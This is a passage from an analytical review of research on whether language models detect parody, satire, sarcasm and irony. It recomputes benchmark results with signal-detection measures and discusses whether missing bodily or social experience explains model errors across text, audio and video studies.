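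A second task in *FanChuan* was to work out which side each commenter was on. This is closer to asking what the commenter is committed to, and it doesn't depend on a definition of parody. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. GPT-4o scored 42.3 per cent on sincere comments and 26.8 on parodies. The other language models fell by 12 to 16 points, and trained classifiers by 5 to 7. The language models probably did worse on parodies because they often took fake support as sincere. Some of the drop could also come from the share of comments on each side, which affects macro-F1 and probably differs between parodies and sincere comments.

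### Satirical sentences without names

In *SeLeRoSa*, Smădu, Iuga and colleagues (2025) collected 13,873 sentences from satirical and ordinary Romanian news sites. About 40 per cent of the sentences are satirical. The researchers used software to replace names of people, places and organisations with placeholders, partly to keep models from learning biases about particular people and institutions. At least three of six student annotators labelled each sentence. The researchers used the majority label and dropped sentences that the annotators found uncertain.

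Some single sentences with the names removed are hard for anyone to judge. One satirical sentence in the collection is just a placeholder for a person followed by the word "contemplative". In an ordinary one, the speaker asks what "we" are supposed to do except hit people on the head in the street. A reader who saw the whole article or knew who was speaking might have no trouble with either. Other sentences are easy to judge on their own, such as a report that two drunks broke a shale gas pipe and an excavator fell into the magma.

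Pairs of annotators gave the same label 71.1 per cent of the time, when about 52 per cent would have agreed by chance. That figure also shows how often all three annotators agreed. Call this share u. When three people split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so

u + (1 − u)/3 = 0.711

which makes u about 0.57. One annotator in three therefore disagreed with the final label on roughly 43 per cent of the sentences, even after the researchers had removed the uncertain ones. Individual annotators matched the final label 85.5 per cent of the time, but their own votes had helped to decide it. A newcomer would probably do worse.

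Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues tested newer models on the same collection in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (October 2026). To find out whether mixing languages makes satire harder to detect, they used software to insert English, German, French or Italian words into the Romanian sentences. Older open models scored between 37 and 55 per cent on macro-F1, where guessing would score about 50. Without any training examples, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 68.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini 69.5. Both did only about two points better on the original Romanian, so the language mixing was not their main problem.

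Some older models scored below chance because they failed to answer in the required format, which counted as an error. Others called almost everything satire. Psychologists separate a judge's sensitivity, which is how well the judge tells two kinds of case apart, from the judge's criterion, which is how readily the judge says yes. A common measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(satire caught) − z(ordinary sentences wrongly flagged)

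where z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A judge who cannot tell the two apart scores 0. Applying this formula to the error rates that Smădu and colleagues report for the original Romanian sentences gives the last column below.

| Model | Macro-F1 (%) | Ordinary sentences called satire (%) | Satirical sentences missed (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9 | 76.3 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
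| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 | 37.5 | 19.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.1 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 1.4 |

GPT-5 mini beat Gemma 3 27B by 21 points on macro-F1, but it was only slightly better at telling satire from ordinary news. Most of the gap arose because Gemma 3 labelled too much news as satire. GPT-6 Luna was the best of the four models at separating the two, but it scored lower than GPT-5 mini because it made the same error. The wording of the question may contribute, since the 2025 paper suggests that asking a model whether a sentence is satirical makes it more likely to answer yes.

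Fine-tuning, or training a model further on labelled examples, raised Gemma 4 31B's score on the mixed-language sentences from 68.1 to 77.5 per cent and Gemma 3 27B's from 37.0 to 75.4. False alarms also fell sharply. Fine-tuning added only labelled text, so these gains did not require a body or a social life. Some of the improvement probably came from learning how readily these annotators called something satire. On the original Romanian, the fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave the annotators' majority label 78.5 per cent of the time, not far below the annotators' own inflated figure of 85.5 per cent.

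The 2026 study also tested larger and newer OpenAI models, but only on a small set. The researchers picked 50 sentences at random, made several mixed-language versions of each, and kept the 391 that people judged good enough. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 per cent, GPT-6.1 Sol 59.1 and GPT-5 61.1. Gemma 4 31B scored 61.8, and 72.6 after fine-tuning.

These low scores are weak evidence about the newest models. The better models did worse on this set than on the full collection of mixed-language sentences, and Smădu and colleagues suggest that those models overreact to patterns in the software's output. But GPT-5 mini also fell from 71.3 per cent on all the original Romanian sentences to 60.1 on the 50 originals, which had no language mixing. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from an unlucky choice of sentences. With only 50 sentences, the margin of error is around 14 percentage points either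 way. The study also left out Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models, so it covers only part of what was available in late 2026.

It is also unclear whether models do better when they reason step by step before answering. In *FanChuan*, the reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on average than models that answered directly. Zheng and colleagues suggest that recognising parody isn't a step-by-step task. But in the 2025 Romanian study, the reasoning model o4-mini labelled 72.5 per cent of sentences correctly, compared with 65.2 per cent for GPT-4.1, the best of the models that answered directly without fine-tuning.

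### Shortcuts

High scores can also mislead, because researchers often label satire by publisher, counting every article from a satirical site as satire. A model can then do well by learning to recognise the site's house style. McHardy and colleagues found models doing this in 2019, according to the 2026 Romanian study. They reduced the problem with adversarial training, which penalises a model if a second classifier can identify an article's source from the model's internal activity.

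The Romanian collection partly guards against this shortcut. People labelled each sentence separately, names have been removed, and sentences from one article never appear in both the training data and the test. But other articles from the same site can appear in both, so a fine-tuned model could still rely partly on house style.

*SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven language models on six datasets. In one of these, tweets counted as sarcastic if their writers had added a tag such as #sarcasm. People may add the tag because they worry that the words alone won't make the sarcasm clear. Once a researcher removes it, both people and models may be unable to tell that the tweet is sarcastic.

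*SarcasmBench* is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 was the best of the language models, but small classifiers trained on each dataset did better on average. Part of that comparison looks unfair. On tweets that their writers had labelled, GPT-4 scored 52.3 per cent after seeing two examples, against 63.5 for a classifier called RoBERTa. GPT-4's figure is the F1 score for sarcastic tweets alone, whereas RoBERTa's must be an average over sarcastic and sincere tweets, because its reported accuracy, precision and recall are otherwise inconsistent. Averaged in the same way, GPT-4's score is about 70.

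Models can also use shortcuts on tests written by machines. Researchers increasingly rely on generated sarcastic remarks, which are easier to produce than real ones are to collect. Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026), in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, found that models were almost perfect on machine-written sarcasm but no better than guessing on human speech. They argue that generated text has low entropy, meaning its words are unusually predictable, and that models pick up these statistical patterns and miss the cues that make a remark ironic. For example, if a generator began most sarcastic remarks with "Oh, wonderful", a model could get nearly full marks by looking for that phrase.

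Mahato and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence for this explanation: the geometry of the models' internal states, an analysis of entropy, and causal interventions, which change something in a system to see what happens to its output. The interventions are potentially the most informative. A model's internal states might reflect how predictable a text is even if the model doesn't use that information to answer, and an intervention can show whether it does.

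The study is a good reason to distrust near-perfect scores on machine-written sarcasm, but its implications for human sarcasm in general are less clear. All five language models in *FanChuan* beat the lazy moderator on all seven sets of human comments, though sometimes only narrowly. The better models in the Romanian study also did well above chance on the original sentences, which came from real news sites. If models guess at random on some human speech, the cause may be that material, or how much of the situation the words preserve, as well as the models themselves.

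### Whether a missing body explains the errors

The Alibaba comments and the TikTok comments about Trump both contain about 5.9 per cent parody, so their F1 scores are easier to compare than most. GPT-4o scored 15.9 per cent on the Alibaba comments and 39.5 per cent on the TikTok ones. It had no body in either test, so something else must explain the difference. The TikTok parodies may be more obvious, since the best trained classifier also did better on them, scoring 24.9 per cent against 16.0. But the gap was much larger for GPT-4o, whose training data probably included more about American politics than about a Chinese mathematics competition.

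This pattern fits the social argument better than the bodily one. The social argument predicts trouble with new in-jokes, which fill some of the Chinese comments. To follow the esports comments, for example, a reader has to know the nicknames of teams and players. The language models did worse than the classifiers at working out which side a parodist was on, and *FanChuan* suggests this was because the topics were too recent for the models' training data.

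But knowing a group's jokes is different from belonging to the group. Small classifiers beat every language model on three of the four Chinese sets. They had no social life either, but they had been trained on labelled comments from the same arguments. On the bride-price comments, RoBERTa beat all the language models after training on only 10 per cent of the data. That result is shaky because the test contained few parodies, and even the best classifier there reached only 22 per cent without context. Still, reading more of what a group writes seems to help a system that takes no part in the group.

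A lack of training on images can't explain all the low scores either. Gemma 3 was trained on images as well as text, and it still labeled three-quarters of the ordinary Romanian sentences as satire.

These collections can't test the argument that AI needs a body, because none of them compares parodies that depend on physical experience with equally hard ones that don't. The lowest scores in *FanChuan* came from the comments about drinking water, but parody was also rarest in that set, and the joke was about overblown engineering rather than thirst.

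## Controlled experiments on irony

Internet comments and headlines differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a model mislabeled one. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one detail of a story and keep the rest the same. Guo and colleagues, who wrote the story about Amy's "superb performance", ran an unusually detailed one. They concluded that language models imitate the understanding of irony without the mental processes that produce it in people, but their results fit other explanations at least as well.

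### One remark in fourteen situations

For the experiment, Guo and colleagues wrote 14 versions of each of ten everyday stories from an earlier brain-imaging study, 140 in all. In the basic version of the opera story, Amy makes the remark to Cathy, who knows how badly they both sang. Amy's words stay the same in every version, though one puts "superb" in quotation marks, so any change in the answers must come from the situation or the punctuation and layout.

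| What changes | Versions | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|
| How the show went | Five, from long applause to booing | How large a mismatch between words and facts it takes |
| Surface cues | Quotation marks, a line break before the remark, or "however" before the bad news | Whether presentation sways the judgement |
| An earlier remark | Cathy predicts a superb performance before the show | The echo account |
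| What the listener knows | Two in which Amy talks to Bob, who was in a bar; one stating that both singers know it went badly | The pretence account |
| Why Amy says it | Two in which she reports to a strict director, one of them adding that she wants to avoid blame | The difference between irony and lying |

On the echo account, Cathy's confident prediction should make Amy's remark more clearly ironic, because it gives Amy a particular thought to mock. On the pretence account, the remark should seem less ironic when Amy makes it to Bob, who cannot tell that she is pretending. In the director versions, Amy's praise is still false, but she has a reason to want the listener to believe it.

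Three hundred Chinese-speaking adults each read 14 of the stories in Chinese, rated how ironic the remark was, and then answered four questions about what the speaker and listener thought. Guo and colleagues gave the same stories to nine language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers tested one of the nine, DeepSeek-V3.1, both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and count it as two models. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

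| Question | People correct (%) | Models correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the remark ironic? | 74.6 | 68.9 |
| Does the speaker believe things went well? | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| Does the speaker want the listener to think so? | 73.2 | 83.6 |
| Will the listener think so? | 76.2 | 82.3 |
| Does the speaker expect the listener to think so? | 76.0 | 84.1 |

The models did better than people on every question except the one about irony. Since 80 of the 140 stories counted as ironic, a judge who called every story ironic would have scored 57 per cent on that question, and the models weren't far above that.

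### Sensitivity and criterion

As with the Romanian satire, it helps to separate sensitivity from criterion. Let H be the share of ironic stories that a judge calls ironic, and F the share of the other stories that the judge also calls ironic. Sensitivity is again

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and the criterion is

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A judge with a c of zero leans neither way, and a negative c means that the judge says "ironic" readily.

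People called 87 per cent of the ironic stories and 38 per cent of the others ironic. On the normal curve, z(0.87) = 1.126 and z(0.38) = −0.305. So d′ is 1.126 + 0.305, or about 1.43, and c is −(1.126 − 0.305)/2, or about −0.41. Guo and colleagues report a d′ of 1.42, which differs because of rounding.

| Judge | Ironic stories called ironic (%) | Other stories called ironic (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
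| People | 87 | 38 | 1.42 | −0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 67 | 2.07 | −1.46 |
| Grok-4 | 99 | 67 | 1.81 | −1.34 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 68 | 1.76 | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99 | 72 | 1.67 | −1.41 |

Every model told the two kinds of story apart better than people did (higher d′), but called far too many of them ironic (much more negative c).

The differences in d′ are less precise than they look. Gemini and Grok-4 have the same percentages in the table but different d′ values. A difference of one story would explain this, with Gemini identifying all 80 ironic stories, Grok-4 identifying 79, and each making 40 false alarms. The human d′ also pools answers from 300 people with different cut-offs for calling a story ironic, which tends to lower it, so the models' advantage over a typical person may be smaller than it appears.

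### Recognising a lie and still calling it ironic

Judging by the totals, the 60 stories not counted as ironic were 20 in which things went well, 20 with an uninformed listener such as Bob, and 20 with a lie. Gemini's 40 false alarms equal the number of stories in the last two groups combined. It probably recognised sincere praise, but labelled nearly all the lies and remarks to uninformed listeners as irony.

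If so, the very negative c is misleading, because a model that was simply too ready to say "ironic" would also have flagged sincere praise. The models did this a little, giving an average irony rating of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the show went smoothly and the applause was polite. But most of their errors seem to come from one confusion.

The version that spells out Amy's motive for lying shows the confusion most clearly. The models' average rating for whether the speaker wanted the listener to believe the praise rose from 0.14 in the basic story to 0.91 in this one. People's ratings rose less, from 0.25 to 0.75. Yet people's irony ratings dropped sharply, while the models' hardly changed. On the usual reading of the statistics, the odds of irony fell to about a ninth of their original value for people and to a little under half for models. For a model that starts at 0.94, halving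 the odds still leaves a rating of nearly 0.9.

Guo and colleagues call this "intent-irony decoupling". In the example of the manager who blamed an intern, a model would correctly identify that the lying deputy wants the chief executive to believe the praise, but would still label the deputy ironic.

### Whether the models lack the mechanism

Guo and colleagues argue that the models detect a conflict between words and facts but lack the second-order theory of mind needed to tell a lie from irony. They suggest this is because people learn irony through social interaction, while models learn which words occur together in text. This explanation would support the social version of step 2, but the experiment did not compare learners with and without social interaction.

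The results are hard to reconcile with the claim about second-order theory of mind. One of the five questions was designed to test that ability by asking whether the speaker expects the listener to think things went well. Models got 84.1 per cent right, and people got 76.0 per cent.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play strategic games against computer opponents. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect, and a good player has to consider how their own choices will change what the employer expects. GPT-5 did about as well as people. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted its depth of reasoning to opponents of different sophistication and beat the human average. These results count against a general inability to reason about what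 others expect, although the games don't require a sense of mockery.

GPT-4.1's results in the inspection game also suggest that a model can have an ability without using it. Its average payoff was 18.5 when it chose a move directly, well below people's. When Sohail and colleagues asked it to predict the employer's move first, and based its own move on that prediction, its average payoff rose to 27.8, about the same as people's.

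Models' ratings of the speaker's intent may also separate ironic stories from the rest better than their ratings of irony do. The 60 stories in which the speaker wants the listener to believe the praise appear to be the same 60 that don't count as ironic, so a low intent rating should indicate irony. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a d′ of 2.67 for intent and 2.07 for irony, and Grok-3 had 2.92 and 1.72. Nine of the ten models separated the stories better by intent, while GPT-5 did slightly worse. People did about the same on both questions. Veale found the same pattern in ironic comparisons, where GPT-4o-mini's ratings of positivity and believability together were a better guide to irony than its direct rating.

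The models thus had most of the information they needed. A moderator can apply this by asking whether the writer wants readers to believe the claim, as well as whether the post is ironic.

The evidence that models ignore echoes is weak for a different reason. Cathy's earlier prediction raised people's irony ratings but barely affected the models' ratings, which were already above 0.9 for the basic stories and had little room to rise. Guo and colleagues explain the small effect of quotation marks this way, and the explanation applies equally to echoes. People don't respond to echoes uniformly either. According to *Uncovering echoic mechanisms in verbal irony comprehension*, an echo helps readers understand ironic criticism but slows them down when the irony is a form of praise.

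### Four other explanations

The models' cut-off may be in the wrong place. If they consistently rate lies at 0.87 and irony at 0.94, a stricter cut-off would separate the two. Guo and colleagues suspect that later training, including training on human feedback, makes models report irony too readily. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) found that later training stages improve models' grasp of implied meaning. Both could be right, since training could improve a model's sensitivity while also lowering its cut-off for reporting irony. Models can also report sarcasm in speech too readily. In *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026), changing only pitch and pauses pushed false alarms as high as 60 per cent.

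The models may also have used the word "irony" more loosely. They were asked for the probability that the remark "constitutes irony or sarcasm", but weren't told what would count. Veale points out that people on social media tag cynical wit, poetic justice and hypocrisy #irony. A singer who assures the director that a disastrous show was superb is ironic in some of those senses. People may have used the word loosely too, since they called 38 per cent of the supposedly non-ironic stories ironic.

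A formula from Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)^2*, helps to show why this explanation is plausible. It describes how a listener could work out a speaker's meaning m from an utterance u in a context c, without knowing which rhetorical strategy r the speaker is using:

P(m | c, u) = Σᵣ P(m | c, u, r) × P(r | c, u)

When someone says "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard, a listener who is 90 per cent sure the remark is ironic, and that the ironic meaning would be "terrible", should be 90 per cent sure the speaker means "terrible". Likewise, a listener who was 90 per cent sure that Amy was being ironic to the director should conclude that she wanted to convey that the show was terrible. The models gave the opposite answer, with an intent rating of 0.91. Their irony ratings therefore don't behave like estimates of the speaker's strategy, and look more like a measure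 of how far the words are from the facts.

The prompt could have encouraged the models to rate lies as ironic. It included an instruction that if a story shows a discrepancy between the literal statement and the true attitude, the irony rating should be consistent with the ratings for belief and intent. Lies involve such a discrepancy, so a model could apply the instruction to them. The prompt also listed irony first among the five ratings, so a model that answered immediately would rate irony before writing anything about intent. The order can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern when it reasoned before answering. Still, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* explains that the instructions and the choice between yes-or-no and graded answers can affect how people and models compare.

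Finally, the 40 stories behind most of the false alarms are variations on only ten plots, translated from English, and translation can affect the results. In *Pragmatic Reasoning for Irony Detection With Large Language Models*, Berg, Pilán and colleagues (2025) gave models material from a study of children's irony comprehension. The models mostly identified the irony, but did worse in Norwegian than in English because of problems with the translation. Some of the answers that Guo and colleagues treat as correct are also debatable. For example, Amy might well say "superb" to Bob ironically, for her own amusement, even though he has no way of knowing.

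### Experiments with the opposite result

Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy wrote 56 pairs of stories for *Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection*. Both stories in a pair end with the same remark, but the events make it sincere in one and sarcastic in the other. Sometimes a single word, such as "quickly" or "slowly", makes the difference. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered 93.3 per cent of the questions about sarcasm correctly, compared with 91.5 per cent for people and 84.8 per cent for the older GPT-4.

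This result may not contradict the finding that people judge irony better, because the two experiments asked for different things. In the pairs that Tamás and colleagues wrote, the remark either fits the facts or is sarcastic, so a judge could do very well just by looking for a conflict between words and facts. That shortcut fails in the other experiment because it includes lies and uninformed listeners. The human comparison is also limited, because the participants were few and were not native English speakers, and some may not have known the rules of the sports in the stories.

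Newer models did even better on *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of stories based on a psychological test for children. One category covers non-literal remarks that express emotion, and includes both sarcastic and sincere versions. With text alone, GPT-5.4 answered every question correctly in 95.2 per cent of these stories and Claude Opus 4.7 in 92.9 per cent. People did so in 75 per cent, but that figure seems to rest on only about eight stories. Another Google model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, drafted the stories and people then corrected them, so Mahato and colleagues' warning about machine-written sarcasm applies here too.

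Chen and colleagues nevertheless doubt that models have a robust theory of mind. In one story, Leo asks his mother for a toy race car and then shouts that he wants a robot instead, but she doesn't hear him. Later she says that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for, and hands him a bag with a robot in it. Leo is surprised because he thought she had heard him and meant that the robots were sold out. Models often answered, wrongly, that Leo thought she *didn't* know he had changed his mind. But people did worse on such stories, scoring 25 per cent, while GPT-5.4 scored 47.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57.1. The errors are therefore poor evidence that models lack something people have.

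Smaller models can make the opposite mistake from the one Guo and colleagues found, and take irony literally. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues describe a teacher who says of a student who did badly on an entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave a probability of 0.99 to the reading that the student is smart. Neither this model nor the ones that saw irony in every lie has a body or a social life, so lacking them doesn't predict which mistake a model will make.

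### How to tell the explanations apart

The existing ratings are enough to test whether the cut-off causes the errors, by comparing a model's rating of the ironic version of each story with its rating of the lie. If the ironic version almost always scores higher, even by a little, a stricter cut-off would fix most of the errors. If neither version reliably scores higher, no cut-off would help.

Testing the other explanations requires a new experiment. It could define irony in the prompt as saying something one does not endorse and intending the listener to notice, drop the consistency rule, and ask about irony in a separate conversation. Human participants would need the same definition. If the models then stopped calling lies ironic, they had probably been using the word loosely or following the prompt too closely. The case that they lack the ability would be much stronger if, even with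 the definition, they could not pick the ironic version out of a pair of new stories written in the language of the test.

Such answers would not show how a model reaches its judgement. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, demonstrate a way to investigate this directly. They studied stories in which an object moves while a character isn't looking, so the character has an outdated belief about where it is. They ran a model on two versions of a story and copied the output of one small component from the first run into the second to see whether the answer changed. Most of their tests used Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model.

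Largely the same components of the model responded when a belief no longer matched the world, when a photograph was out of date, and when a copied list in a computer program no longer matched the original. Adding a signal taken from the photograph stories changed the model's answers about beliefs at least as strongly as adding one taken from the belief stories. The model therefore seems to rely partly on a general detector of mismatches, though Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also has components specific to beliefs.

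They did not test irony. But if models use a similar detector to compare a speaker's words with the facts, it would respond to Amy whether she was joking with Cathy or lying to the director. That would explain why the models give lies high irony ratings. Their intent ratings distinguish the joke from the lie, so the high irony ratings would not show that their grasp of intent is superficial.

The same copying method could test whether intent and irony are disconnected inside a model. Researchers would find the components that drive its intent rating and copy their output from the director story into the Cathy story, using a prompt that defines irony clearly. If the intent rating rises and the irony rating falls with it, the model does use intent to judge irony, and the original gap probably came from the wording of the question. If only the intent rating changes, the disconnection that Guo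 and colleagues describe is real.

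## Whether sound, images and video help models

If language models misread parody because they lack senses, giving them sound and pictures should help. Adding them is the nearest thing to a direct test of the argument that AI needs a body, because researchers can give a model a new sense while changing little else, which they cannot do with people.

Many models already learn from images and sound, so step 3 of the argument has to be narrower for them. The narrower claim is that a system trained on text and recordings still has no body that acts or has needs, and takes no part in social life.

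Researchers can add sound and pictures to a model's training or to the remark it has to judge. Richer training might improve the model's grasp of concepts, which is what the bodily argument is about. A recording of the remark only gives more clues to what that speaker meant. People who have heard voices all their lives can still miss the sarcasm in an email because they can't hear the sender. Similarly, if a model does better with a recording, it may be because the recording provides a missing clue, not because the model understands the concept better.

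### Training on images

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of four models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini on images too. The ratings used 18 scales. Seven measured qualities such as how pleasant or exciting something is. Six measured how much people experience it through a particular sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they use a particular part of the body, such as the legs or torso.

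People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Trained on images | General scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Movement scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
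| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models did best on the kind of knowledge that a spoof award citation calls for. GPT-3.5's ratings of how good or bad things are correlated at 0.90 with people's. Both text-only models fell short on every sensory and movement scale, which fits the prediction that text-trained systems will have more trouble with parodies of exercise classes than with parodies of award citations. But the study did not test parody, and a model could misjudge how much people use their torsos when they hug yet still recognize a fitness instructor who congratulates clients on fainting as parody.

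GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closely tied to vision, such as how easy something is to picture. How closely a scale was tied to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement across scales, and for 26 per cent when Xu and colleagues compared Gemini with PaLM. Images probably helped, but they weren't the only difference between the models. GPT-4 also improved greatly on taste, and images are an unlikely explanation for that because people's ratings for taste have almost no correlation with their ratings for vision. On the taste scale, GPT-3.5 resembled people less than people resemble one another by 2.79 standard deviations, and GPT-4 by only 0.05. Xu and colleagues say the effect of images is hard to isolate because the companies disclose so little about training.

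Newer models still differ from people when they have to choose what to mention. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list properties of concepts, and found a large, consistent gap between people and 21 models on abstract concepts. But a model may have learned more than it lists. The same study looked inside two of Google's Gemma 3 models and found features related to the senses, internal states and social life.

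### Hearing the remark

*When Models Hear What They Expect* tested two speech-capable Qwen models on 2,705 clips of Mandarin stand-up comedy and 1,202 clips from English-language sitcoms, about half of them sarcastic. The models got one of five inputs:

- the transcript
- the voice
- the voice with a filter that removed the words but kept the pitch and rhythm
- the transcript and the voice
- the transcript and the filtered voice

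In the study, giving the larger model, Qwen3-Omni, the voice as well as the transcript mainly made it call more clips sarcastic. As a share of all clips, false alarms rose by 9.8 percentage points in English and 8.6 in Mandarin, while misses fell by 7.5 and 9.7 points. Total errors therefore rose by 2.3 points in English and fell by 1.1 in Mandarin. These results are less bleak than the study's summary, which says that adding audio raised false alarms without finding more sarcasm.

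*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to separate sensitivity from criterion. They tested the smaller model, Qwen2.5-Omni, on 406 of the Mandarin clips. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts using the earlier formulas.

| Input | Sarcastic clips caught | Sincere clips called sarcastic | d′ | c |
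|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 115 of 187 | 97 of 219 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Transcript and voice | 149 of 187 | 140 of 219 | 0.47 | −0.59 |

Adding the voice changed the model's answer on 77 clips, always from "not sarcastic" to "sarcastic". The new answer was right on 34 of them and wrong on 43. The model's ability to tell sarcastic clips from the others hardly changed.

Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the measure. The F1 score for sarcastic clips alone rises from 57.6 to 62.6 per cent, but macro-F1, which also counts performance on the sincere clips, falls from 58.4 to 54.8. The two studies appear to conflict because *When Models Hear What They Expect* uses the first measure and reports that audio helps this model in Mandarin, while Li and colleagues use the second and report that it hurts. The first measure is also easy to score well on. When half the clips are sarcastic,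 a judge who calls every clip sarcastic scores 67 per cent, about what Qwen3-Omni scored on most of the English transcripts.

Li and colleagues found that adding the voice helped Qwen2.5-Omni on 181 of the English clips. The model caught 21 more sarcastic clips and made only 10 more false alarms. But sitcom recordings can include audience laughter, which is a clue separate from the speaker's voice. *When Models Hear What They Expect* used software to remove the laughter, and scores from the voice alone generally fell, most in English. The software may also have removed useful details of the voice, so the laughter may not explain the whole drop.

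The models also relied on the wrong cues, so they can evidently learn shortcuts from sound as well as from text. In the English clips, sarcastic speech was louder and lower in pitch than sincere speech. In the Mandarin clips, it had more pausing overall and more rises and falls in pitch. The models' false alarms instead tended to occur with raised pitch and irregular pauses. The experiment that pushed false alarms as high as 60 per cent raised the pitch by only 8.8 per cent and lengthened existing pauses. The opposite edits corrected between 30 and 56 per cent of the false alarms. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview was less affected, but the original edits still changed 5 to 17 per cent of its correct answers.

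A comparison with people suggests that models struggle partly because they understand speech poorly. Scott, Züfle and Niehues (2025), in *MuSaG*, collected statements from German satirical television shows and had people and models judge them from the transcript, the sound or the silent video. On the 155 statements whose labels were unanimous, the best text model had a macro-F1 of 87.8 per cent from transcripts, and people had 86.1. From sound, people had 87.9 per cent and the best model had 66.8. The recordings contain all the words in the transcripts, so a model that understood speech well should have scored no lower from sound.

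People gained less than two points from hearing these statements, but hearing made a large difference in the email experiment. Television satirists may write lines that readers can recognize as jokes without hearing them.

### Where extra channels raise scores

Adding sound or video often does raise scores. All the figures below are macro-F1 except those for Spanish television sarcasm, which are accuracy.

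| Material | Text (%) | Text and sound (%) | Text, sound and video (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish satire and news | 84.5 | 88.3 | not tested |
| Spanish television sarcasm | 89.0 | 91.9 | 93.1 |
| German television, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.7 | 86.9 | 83.4 |
| English-language sitcoms, Qwen2.5-Omni | 53.9 | 61.8 | 62.2 |
| Mandarin stand-up, Qwen2.5-Omni | 58.4 | 54.8 | 56.3 |

The first row comes from *UMU-Ev at SatiSPeech-IberLEF 2025* (Valero-Vilella, 2025), which describes the winning entry in a competition to detect satire from speech and transcripts together. The second comes from *¡Qué maravilla! Multimodal Sarcasm Detection in Spanish* (2021). The German figures come from Scott and colleagues, and the last two rows come from Li and colleagues.

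The Spanish satire result is the most relevant to parody, but the system may have relied partly on a shortcut. Barceló Milkova, Casamayor Segarra and colleagues (2025), in *ELiRF-UPV at SatiSPeech-IberLEF 2025*, explain that the satirical clips came from comedy programmes such as *El Intermedio*, and the others from news sources such as Antena 3 Noticias. A classifier could therefore tell the clips apart by the presenters' voices or the programmes' music. Length was also a clue, because the news clips tended to be longer. Experts checked the labels by hand, but that doesn't remove these clues. A fairer test would use programmes absent from the training data and include comedians speaking seriously.

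Images also seem to help. *A Multi-Modal Method for Satire Detection using Textual and Visual Cues* (2020) found that a system using both headlines and images beat systems that used only one. In *MMSD3.0* (2025), a test of sarcasm in posts with several images, text-only systems clearly beat image-only ones, and using both was only slightly better than using text alone.

### Videos with an unstated point

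Sorting clips into sarcastic and sincere doesn't show whether a model understands the joke. In *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain short social media videos that look trivial or absurd but make a point, often through irony or satire. They collected 1,000 of these videos, and five people watched every one and agreed on a written explanation. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, then judged whether each model's explanation had substantially the same meaning as theirs.

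The best model, Qwen3-Omni, succeeded on 61.4 per cent of the videos, compared with 99.7 per cent for the human baseline. The human figure may overstate how well people do in general, because Wang and colleagues dropped videos whose meaning annotators could not agree on. They also tested only open models, so the results do not show what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do.

To find out how much the sound and pictures mattered, Wang and colleagues used software to transcribe the speech and on-screen text, and gave only this text to a version of Qwen3-Omni. It scored 4.00 out of 12 on their marking scheme, which is 80 per cent of the 4.98 the model scored with the full video. On the 37 videos whose point depended on both on-screen text and pictures, the text-only score was only 28 per cent of the full-video score.

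In one animated video, an artist is about to draw a portrait on an upright sheet of paper, sees the sitter, and turns the paper sideways. The joke is that the sitter is too wide for portrait orientation. A transcript could not have conveyed this, but the eight systems had the video and none of them mentioned the turn. One described the shirts and the easel at length, and Qwen3-Omni made up a story in which the sitter disliked the finished picture.

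All eight systems did worse on the 235 videos that depended on pictures than on the rest, while the human baseline was almost perfect on both. Some jokes are impossible to get without sound or images, but a model that has them may still miss the detail that matters.

### Recordings and bodies

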